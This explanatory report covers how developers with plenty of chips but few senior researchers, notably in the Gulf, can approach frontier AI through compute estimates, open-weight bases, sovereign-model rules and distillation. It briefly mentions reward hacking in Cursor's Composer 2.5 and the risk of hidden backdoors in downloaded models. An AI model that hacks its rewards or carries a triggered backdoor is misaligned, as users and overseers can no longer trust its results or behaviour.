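# How developers with abundant compute but few senior researchers can approach the AI frontier

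## What it means to have the compute but not the researchers

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Training one of the strongest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's, running together for weeks or months. This computing power is called compute. Training also takes people who have run such a job before. A government or a rich company can order the chips if the United States permits the sale, but the people are scarcer, and most of them already work for a handful of companies.

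Several developers, the best known of them in the Gulf, now own or host large numbers of chips but employ few people who have led the training of a leading model. They can start from a model that someone else has published, train on a stronger model's answers, or hire a team abroad, and since 2026 they can also give part of the research to AI agents. How close these approaches bring them to the frontier, meaning the capability of the strongest models at a given date, depends partly on what the missing researchers would have done.

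### How a developer trains a model

A model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, store what it has learned. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, sets most of them. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after every batch to improve later predictions. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Many developers then continue training the same way on a smaller, more selective mix of code, mathematics, long documents or machine-written text. They call this mid-training, though teams draw its boundary with pre-training in different places.

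The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on worked examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as a question paired with a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. This stage uses chips less efficiently because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. To estimate costs, Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning reach 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning reaches less.

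Developers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A rule of thumb gives the total for a pre-training run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, has applied this rule to GLM-4, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Ten trillion tokens and a speculative 200 billion parameters give 6 × 2×10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate's accuracy depends on both the token and parameter counts, and many developers publish neither.

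Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the rule counts only the active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the rule's result for 22 billion parameters and about 36 trillion tokens. Using all 235 billion would overstate the compute almost elevenfold.

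### Experiments take more compute than the final run

Before the final run that produces a named model, a company runs experiments at several scales, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the spending on research and development compute goes to final runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to final runs. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their totals in Hong Kong stock-market filings. The estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while jobs fail or researchers hunt for a bug, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

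Senior researchers are valuable because they reduce the time that chips sit idle. They choose which experiments to run, since every large test takes chips away from another one. They also diagnose failed runs. When a run goes wrong in its third week, the cause may be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a setting chosen a month earlier, and they have to decide whether to stop, go back to an earlier checkpoint or carry on while thousands of chips wait.

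Their third task is to judge which methods will still work at full size. Small tests can be misleading because some methods pay off more as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Testing whether a method scales is expensive, and so is being wrong about it in a very large run. Published rules are of limited help. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which give the best ratio of training data to parameters for a fixed amount of compute. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, recent models have used 20 times more data per parameter than that. A team that followed the Chinchilla ratio would therefore build a very different model from those that experienced teams build.

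A developer behind the frontier should be able to skip some experiments by learning what has worked elsewhere, and Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in companies' compute spending. If followers need fewer experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their compute. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, though MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but both followers spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs. A developer without senior researchers would therefore be spending most of its research compute on the work it is least able to direct.

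### Two opposite shortages

A developer is compute-rich and talent-poor if it has enough chips to train large models but few people who have led such training. The opposite case is better known. Many Chinese laboratories have skilled researchers but far fewer chips than their American rivals. In 2025, the American developer Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

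In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether skill can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A lab with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI judged the third option the most useful, perhaps cutting the compute needed several-fold, but thought all three together were probably too weak to close the gap. It concluded that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, though it described its evidence as limited.

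Even if compute matters most, Epoch AI's comparison does not show that a developer with compute but few researchers is better placed than one with researchers but little compute. Epoch thinks the compute-rich companies it compared probably also have the best people, and they pay junior researchers about twice what the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Because these companies seem to have both, their results don't show what compute would achieve alone.

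Estimates for single models give a rougher view. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI lists a model's ECI score beside its training compute when it has estimates of both.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | May 2023 | 2.4×10²³ | 103.5 |
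| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | Sept 2023 | 2.5×10²³ | 112.4 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Jan 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Falcon-40B and Qwen-14B used almost the same compute, four months apart, but their scores differed by nine points. By the rule of thumb, the Abu Dhabi team used its compute to train 40 billion parameters on about one trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained 14 billion parameters on about three trillion. That choice, better data or four months of general progress may each explain part of the gap. Grok 4 used over seven times the estimated compute of GPT-5 and scored no higher. xAI is not short of experienced staff, so this comparison is not direct evidence about talent, but it shows that much more compute does not always produce a more capable model. Five months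 after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on less than a tenth of the compute, which shows how close a skilled laboratory with little compute can get by following others.

### Who fits the description

Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, has spread its AI effort over several organizations: the state-backed technology group G42 and its cloud division, Core42; the Technology Innovation Institute, a research laboratory; a university devoted to AI, which developed the K2 models; and the investment fund MGX. Saudi Arabia has put its effort into one company, Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

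These developers' compute is easy to judge from outside because governments announce chip approvals. Their talent is harder to judge because companies rarely publish how many of their staff have led a large training run. Falcon-40B shows that Abu Dhabi had people who could train a respectable model from scratch in 2023, so "talent-poor" means having few such people compared with the developer's chips and with the teams at leading laboratories.

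Meta is a useful test because it fell behind despite having the money and the chips. It does not fit the definition, since it had already trained several generations of its Llama models before it hired heavily for a new laboratory. Epoch AI still counted the outcome as unknown on 7 April 2026. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on the ECI, within three points of OpenAI's best model at the time. One release cannot show that the hiring caused this result, but a company with Meta's budget can at least try to fix a shortage of researchers by spending on hiring.

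### Whose chips they are

In 2025 the United States approved the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war*, 2026). Those were still the latest figures for both countries when Wilkins, in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*, compared them with a larger approval for Qatar that Washington announced on 23 November 2026. The figures are limits on purchases and don't show how many chips either company has running.

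UAE government agencies and two Emirati companies no longer need a licence to receive advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, set out this standing exemption in July 2026 in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The law firm Steptoe identifies the companies as G42 and Core42, the only Emirati commercial entities on the approved list. The exemption for agencies does not cover government-owned corporations, contractors or grantees, and a shipment qualifies only if every end user is approved. An Abu Dhabi start-up therefore still needs its own licence, and a state-funded research institute may need one too, depending on whether BIS treats it as an agency.

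The two companies will also lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it. Nobody outside the Commerce Department seems to know what becoming a US company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists possibilities ranging from incorporating in an American state to selling a majority stake, which G42 has reportedly discussed. Saudi Arabia's position is even weaker because Washington can revoke Humain's licence.

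Many of the chips in the Gulf will not serve Gulf developers. The July rule gave eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, licence-free status for their own data centres in the UAE. Of the 300,000 chips approved for Qatar, up to 200,000 will go into American-owned data centres there, and the rest will go to QAI, a state-owned company. Humain announced an 84-megawatt expansion in October 2026 and has set aside 50 megawatts of it for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Gulf companies also have computing capacity abroad. Core42, for example, is enlarging a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts. What a Gulf developer can train with therefore depends on which chips it controls, whatever country they are in.

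Even so, 35,000 chips is a lot. At the speed that Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's older H800 chip (9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP a second), and at 25% of that peak, 35,000 chips perform about 7.5×10²³ FLOP a day. They could repeat Falcon-40B's training in eight hours, Kimi K2.5's in eight days and GPT-5's in about three months. The GB300 is faster, so the true times would be shorter. Experiments would add much more time. If final runs took the same share of the cluster's time as they took of OpenAI's spending in 2024, a run the size of GPT-5's and the experiments behind it would occupy all 35,000 chips for two and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. The Gulf companies can supply the compute for a large final run far more easily than for a frontier laboratory's programme of experiments, so other people's results are very valuable to them.

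### How near is near-frontier

A near-frontier model is within a stated number of months or index points of the frontier across many kinds of task. The frontier moves quickly. On 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, set a record of 174 on the ECI. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. OpenAI has since released two newer models, which the blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #196*, so 174 is a mid-November figure. Scales differ between indexes, so a gap in points is meaningful only if the index is named. The same Claude model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

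The most useful yardstick for developers short of researchers is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model available that day and finding the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in an earlier study that ran to October 2025. The test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

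The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. In late April, for example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress, which is closer to the strict figure than to the headline one.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think the real gap is wider than measured. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their strongest models. But the measured gap could also be too wide if testers run more closed models, because the first model past a threshold has often had a lucky score, as *How far behind are open models?* points out.

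The lag also varies by task. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in its cyber tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June. It had earlier measured six to ten months. If near-frontier means within six months, the best open-weight models qualify on general capability by either of Epoch AI's tests, and they are right at the limit on cyber capabilities.

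## Building on an open-weight model

A developer with few senior researchers can start from an open-weight model, which is four to six months behind the frontier, and skip pre-training, the stage it is least able to lead. The developer trains another company's finished weights further on its own data, as the Abu Dhabi team behind K2 Think did with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B.

Building on a base reuses another model's weights, so the new model starts with everything the base has learned, including its errors. Distillation trains a separate model on a stronger model's answers, which is possible even if the stronger model's weights are secret. A developer can also copy a published method, such as a network design or a way of mixing training data, and train a model from scratch. That demands the most of the team, because papers leave out much of what their authors know.

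Many projects combine these approaches. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes Fanar-27B, a model from Qatar that continues training from the weights of Google's Gemma 3 and also learns from reasoning traces that Alibaba's Qwen models generated.

### From the download to a derived model

The choice of base model matters because the developer inherits its size and its gaps. The Fanar team chose Gemma 3 because it already knew some Arabic, processed long texts efficiently and had a licence that allowed both research and deployment. Licences can vary even within one model family. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5, including the 32-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone modify and sell the software. It released the 3-billion-parameter model under a research licence and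 the largest, with 72 billion parameters, under a separate licence.

The next step is to extend the vocabulary, though some projects can skip it. A model reads and writes text as tokens from a fixed list, and a list built mostly from English handles other languages badly. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, often split Arabic words into single letters or even bytes. Arabic text therefore took more tokens, which slowed training and answering and reduced how much text fit in each prompt.

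Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority built its ALLaM models on Llama 2. In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) explain that they built an Arabic token list and merged it into Llama 2's. Llama 2 had no embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model) for the new tokens, so the team split each one into tokens from the old list and averaged their embeddings. The model learned Arabic much faster from these starting values than from random ones. Adding many tokens at once can still damage what a model knows. *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (2024) describes adding Arabic word pieces gradually during training instead.

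Continued pre-training continues a model's next-token training on new data, such as Arabic books or program code. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it gains new ones. Bari and colleagues limited it by mixing English into the Arabic data. They compared six ratios on up to 20 billion tokens each and chose 45% Arabic and 55% English. They also kept the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, at the low value where Llama 2's training had ended. When they raised it, performance in English usually dropped sharply.

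The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, where more data does not always help. The ALLaM team cut its 12 million worked examples to 6 million through stricter filtering and got about the same scores. For the last stage, it used preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The team chose this over a fuller form of reinforcement learning because its time and computing set-up were limited. In early tests on small datasets, quality suffered even when only 0.1% of the pairs were faulty.

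Abundant compute helps most with continued pre-training on trillions of tokens and with reinforcement learning, and it also allows comparisons like the six language mixes. It is much less useful for picking a base, spotting faulty examples or deciding between two versions of a model when their benchmark scores disagree. But a bad adaptation run usually wastes hours or days, rather than the months that can be lost in pre-training from scratch, so a developer with many chips can replace some judgement with trial and error if it has tests that it trusts.

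### How much compute a base saves

The rule of thumb for training compute gives a rough idea of the saving. Pre-training a 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes

6 × 3.2×10¹⁰ × 1.8×10¹³ ≈ 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP

and fine-tuning the same model on 10 billion tokens takes

6 × 3.2×10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.9×10²¹ FLOP

or 1,800 times less. The 18 trillion is the size that the Qwen Team gives for the pre-training dataset of the whole Qwen2.5 series, up from 7 trillion for Qwen2. The team gives no separate count for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the calculation assumes that this model went through the full dataset once.

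Most serious adaptations use more than 10 billion tokens. The Fanar team's runs total about 166 billion. Alibaba used far more for its own specialised models. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports over 1 trillion tokens of extra training data for Qwen2.5-Math and over 5.5 trillion for Qwen2.5-Coder. The table shows how long it would take to train a 32-billion-parameter model on these amounts, using either the 256 H100 chips that the Fanar team had or the 35,000 newer chips that G42 and Humain may each buy. The times again assume 25% of the H800's peak speed; the H100 has the same peak speed.

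| Training run | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 256 chips | Time on 35,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training from scratch | 18 trillion | 3.5×10²⁴ | 21 months | 4.6 days |
| Continued pre-training, as for Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.5 trillion | 1.1×10²⁴ | 6 months | 34 hours |
| Continued pre-training, as for Fanar-27B | 166 billion | 3.2×10²² | 6 days | 1 hour |
| Fine-tuning | 10 billion | 1.9×10²¹ | 8 hours | 4 minutes |

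The last column is idealised, because a model this small could not use 35,000 chips efficiently at once, but it still suggests that the benefit of starting from an open-weight base depends on how much compute a developer has. With 256 chips, pre-training a model like Qwen2.5-32B is infeasible, so the compute saving is decisive. G42 or Humain could repeat the whole run in about a week, so a base would mostly save them the experiments, data cleaning and failed runs that came before it.

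The table also covers only single clean runs. The Fanar team used about 75,000 chip-hours on pre-training, while its three main runs should have needed about 30,000 at the assumed speed. Trial runs, lower efficiency or both would explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can add far more compute, as the American company Cursor found with a coding model.

### Arabic models from Saudi Arabia and Qatar

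Bari and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on another 1.2 trillion tokens and the 70-billion version on another 600 billion. Half of their 540 billion Arabic tokens were machine-translated from English. On an Arabic version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, their 70-billion model scored 75.9% and Meta's chat version of Llama 2 scored 40.8%. On the English test, the scores were 75.4% and 61.2%. These comparisons combine the effects of continued pre-training and fine-tuning, so they don't show how much each contributed.

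Much of this lead disappeared when Meta released its next generation, Llama 3, in 2024. With no special Arabic training, Llama 3 scored 60.1% on another Arabic translation of MMLU, against ALLaM's 62.2%, and was slightly ahead in English and in Arabic mathematics. A developer that spends a year adapting one base model can find that the next one does nearly as well without any adaptation.

The ALLaM team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, first on 4 trillion English tokens and then on the 1.2 trillion mixed tokens. It clearly beat the adapted model of the same size. Humain has since offered a 7-billion-parameter ALLaM with open weights, which Abbas and colleagues classify as trained from scratch.

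A Qatari institute made the same comparison and got the opposite result. *Fanar* (2025) describes two models that the institute trained on the same trillion or so tokens. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained from scratch, and the other had 9 billion and started from Google's Gemma 2. The Gemma-based model was stronger. The total amount of training may explain both results. ALLaM's from-scratch model trained on 5.2 trillion tokens and its adapted model on 3.2 trillion, counting Llama 2's original 2 trillion. The Qatari from-scratch model trained on only about one trillion, whereas Gemma 2 had already trained on trillions.

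For its second generation, the Qatari team stopped training from scratch and continued from Gemma 3 instead. It estimated that pre-training a competitive 27-billion-parameter model would take 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, far more compute than it had available. After testing the settings on a much smaller Gemma model, it did three training runs on different data mixes. Each run had an optional final phase of 8 billion tokens, called annealing, in which the learning rate falls to zero.

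| Version | Arabic average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 base | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Curated text, 50 billion tokens | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| The same, after annealing | 65.1% | 79.5% |
| Translated parallel text, 30 billion tokens | 57.3% | 80.2% |
| The same, after annealing | 65.6% | 79.7% |
| Final merged model | 66.6% | 80.1% |

Training on fifty billion tokens of carefully chosen text did not improve the Arabic score until a short annealing phase followed. Training on translated text lowered the score by six points, but annealing more than reversed the loss. A team that judged these runs by their scores before annealing would have discarded useful work. The final model is a weighted average of the parameters from all three runs, and the averaging added another point with almost no compute.

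Fanar-27B scored 3.3 points higher than its own base model on the Arabic average. Abbas and colleagues lead with larger gains, such as 9.1 points on an Arabic knowledge test, but those compare it with the older 9-billion-parameter model. The tests differ, but a good part of the 9.1-point gain probably came from switching to a bigger and newer Gemma.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, released its own model, Composer 2, in March 2026. It acknowledged that the model started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, only after outsiders had worked this out. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pre-training on data made up mostly of code. It spent most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000 and finished with a short round of fine-tuning. It then used reinforcement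 learning on coding tasks. To check that the continued pre-training was worthwhile, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, and the gains carried through to that model's results after reinforcement learning.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model supplied about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The base, Kimi K2.5, took an estimated 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, so Cursor's share would be about 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP if Robinson counted in the same way. The 35,000 Gulf chips would need more than three weeks to supply that much compute, and longer in practice because part of it went to reinforcement learning. At this scale, abundant compute does give a developer an advantage.

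In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights and uses 25 times as many machine-written coding tasks. The Indian Express reported that it matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in evaluations. Cursor warned that the machine-written tasks made the model more prone to reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Composer specialises in coding, so these results do not make it a near-frontier model. Cursor had raised $2.3 billion the year before and could afford researchers, so Composer is better evidence of what can be built on an open-weight model than of what an inexperienced team would build.

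The episode also raised a licence question. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products that earn more than $20 million a month to display the model's name prominently. Cursor reportedly earns over $2 billion a year, well above that threshold, but its launch did not mention Kimi. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

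### When a model counts as one's own

Cursor's customers mostly wanted a good coding tool, but governments that pay for a national model also care where it came from. In 2025, South Korea began a contest to develop independent AI models, with state-funded chips and data for the teams and eliminations about every six months. It had to decide how much borrowing to allow. Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the science ministry defines a domestic model as one whose developer does everything from design to pre-training, which excludes fine-tuned foreign models.

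Around the turn of the year, three of the five teams faced accusations of borrowing from Chinese models:

- **Upstage.** The head of a rival start-up claimed that its 100-billion-parameter model derived from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, because some of the parameters looked alike. Upstage held a public session on 2 January 2026 and showed training logs and intermediate versions that began from random values. The accuser apologised and admitted that the similarity he had found was not enough to prove copying, as Newsspace (2026) reported.
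- **SK Telecom.** Critics noted that parts of its model resembled one of DeepSeek's. The company replied that the resemblance was in the code for running the model, Digital Today reported, and had nothing to do with how it had trained the weights.
- **Naver Cloud.** Its model used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers for the language model, whose weights closely matched those of Alibaba's Qwen. Naver told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder was a compatible tool that it could replace with its own.

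The ministry disqualified Naver on 15 January. *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that scores alone would have eliminated only NC AI. Officials said that a team could use open-source work but had to show that it had reset the weights and retrained them on its own data. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, object that the government decided on this requirement only after the teams had submitted their models. They add that the encoders were separate networks feeding into a language model that Naver had built.

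The rule allows teams to copy methods but not weights. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out who can train a model, since a team that borrows a component has not shown that it can make one. The rule makes less sense as a test of dependence on foreign developers, because a downloaded encoder keeps working whatever Alibaba does next. It is also easier to enforce against reused weights, which statistically match the original, than against training on another model's answers.

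Fanar-27B would fail the Korean test. Abbas and colleagues still call the Fanar platform sovereign and say that it has no dependency on external AI providers, although its language model started from Google's weights and its image-understanding model from Alibaba's. They mean that Qatar runs the system and controls its data and further training. Both uses of the word are defensible, but a government should know which one applies before it funds a "sovereign" model.

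The contest also produced evidence that training from scratch may be cheaper than it looks. Motif, a start-up that took a vacant place, trained Motif 3, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The ministry still eliminated Motif in August because it did less well on usability. Kan and colleagues estimate that the company, which has fewer than 30 staff, spent about $15 million on compute, including experiments. Any Gulf government could pay that, but Motif's result also depended on a few people who knew how to use the money.

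### Whether a derived model can beat its base

A derived model can exceed the model it came from, because further training can improve the weights in the same way as earlier training did. ALLaM beat its base model, Llama 2, in both Arabic and English, and Fanar-27B beat its base model, Gemma 3, in Arabic. Alibaba built mathematics and coding models by training its own Qwen2.5 further.

The claim is partly true, because a base model's size usually stays fixed. Bari and colleagues found that their smaller models got worse at an English language test as they learned Arabic, while the 70-billion-parameter model had room to improve in both. Gains also come mostly in the areas the new data covers. Fanar-27B improved by 3.3 points in Arabic and by 0.1 in English, so a developer that wants broad improvement has to train on a broad range of data, at a cost closer to that of the original run. Cursor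 is now working with SpaceX's AI division on a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute.

Improving on the base model is also easier than catching up with the frontier. A developer that starts from a model four to six months behind the frontier and spends three months adapting it has to make up seven to nine months of progress to match the frontier at release. Specialists like Cursor may manage that in one field, but the evidence from ALLaM and Fanar indicates that general models gain much less.

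### What the base's maker still controls

A developer that downloads a model's weights seldom learns what data the model was trained on, so it may not be able to tell whether that data included the test questions on which the model scores well. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* adds that having the weights is not enough to rule out a backdoor, meaning behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, though the venture capital firm has no evidence of one in any Chinese model. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, and modifying a model may bring legal duties.

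Developers who build on open models also depend on future releases. Qwen models were the base for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024, according to a count cited by Sequoia Capital. If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, existing products would keep working but would fall behind. Sequoia has a reason to stress this danger because it wants American companies to fill the gap, but developers in the Gulf face the same risk.

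The companies that matter most have different policies, and these can change quickly:

- **Alibaba** has long published some models and kept others back. It offered two versions of Qwen2.5 only as a paid service, and in April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that it was tilting further towards closed releases.
- **Meta** argued strongly for open models in July 2024. By April 2026 it reportedly meant to keep its next generation closed at first and to offer open versions "eventually".
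- **DeepSeek** has been the most consistent. It published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and has gone on publishing those of its main models. Several Chinese companies followed its example, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models.

Licences are tightening as well. Kan and colleagues point out that any company earning more than $20 million a year from selling access to models must now negotiate with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3, the successor to the model behind Composer. Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, but have announced no decision.

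Cursor told two US House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to the committees' November 2026 report, which *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes. Gulf developers may also face American pressure to drop these models, because they depend on American export approvals for their chips. In September, Kan and colleagues judged Motif 3 the best open model from outside China, ahead of the strongest American ones, but its maker had just lost its government support.

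## Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer that does not want to depend on another company's weights can use distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student can be any size and start from any weights.

Distillation originally meant training a model to match a stronger model's output probabilities, but most people now use the word for training only on the stronger model's text.

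### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program then picks one. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google proposed training a student to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. The loss, meaning the number that training tries to reduce, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(x) × log( T(x) / S(x) )

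T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The logarithm measures how much higher the teacher's probability for a token is than the student's. Multiplying by T(x) gives the most weight to tokens with a high teacher probability. The total is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is

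0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.21

using natural logarithms. An ordinary training text would contain only the word Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also contain the information that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne, so each token teaches the student more.

Swapping the two models changes the divergence. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) calls the version above the forward KL and the swapped version, KL(S ‖ T), the reverse KL. Forward KL becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to an output the teacher is fairly likely to produce, so minimising it pushes the student to cover the teacher's full range of outputs. Reverse KL penalises the student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, which pushes it towards a narrower set of safe answers.

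### Copying the teacher's text

Most developers cannot use either formula with a closed teacher. Companies sell access to closed models through an API, which lets programs send questions and receive answers. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), these APIs don't provide the probabilities that the original method needs. Open teachers can also be a problem when they come from a different model family than the student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) points out that different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up.

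The developer collects the teacher's written answers and trains the student to predict them token by token. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text written by a model. For reasoning tasks, the usual procedure, as Kajitsuka and colleagues describe it, is to take questions with known answers, have the teacher write out its reasoning and an answer to each, discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, and train the student on the rest.

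Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that training on randomly sampled teacher answers moves the student's parameters, on average, in the same direction as minimizing the forward KL would. Generated text therefore provides a noisy estimate of the same update. The proof assumes unfiltered samples. A developer that keeps only correct answers deliberately departs from that assumption because it wants the student to copy the teacher at its best.

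### Letting the student write first

A student that has learned only from the teacher's text has a weakness. When it works alone, it makes small mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and nothing in its training showed it how to continue from them. Researchers call this exposure bias. On-policy distillation avoids it by training the student on its own writing:

1. The student writes an answer to a question.
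2. The teacher processes that answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token, considering everything that came before it.
3. For each token, the developer takes the difference log T(x) − log S(x). Training makes the token more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that repeating these steps reduces the reverse KL, summed over all the tokens in the answer. In the example above, the student would score +0.56 for writing "Canberra" and −0.92 for writing "Sydney". On-policy distillation scores every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives the whole answer one score, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

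The second step requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote. A developer can compute them by running the teacher on its own chips, but it needs the teacher's weights to do so.

### Several teachers for one student

Developers use on-policy distillation inside their own projects. Reinforcement learning works differently for mathematics, coding and following instructions, and the tasks can interfere with each other when a developer trains one model on all three. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a method from Peking University and the Chinese company Xiaomi, separates the tasks and recombines them at the end.

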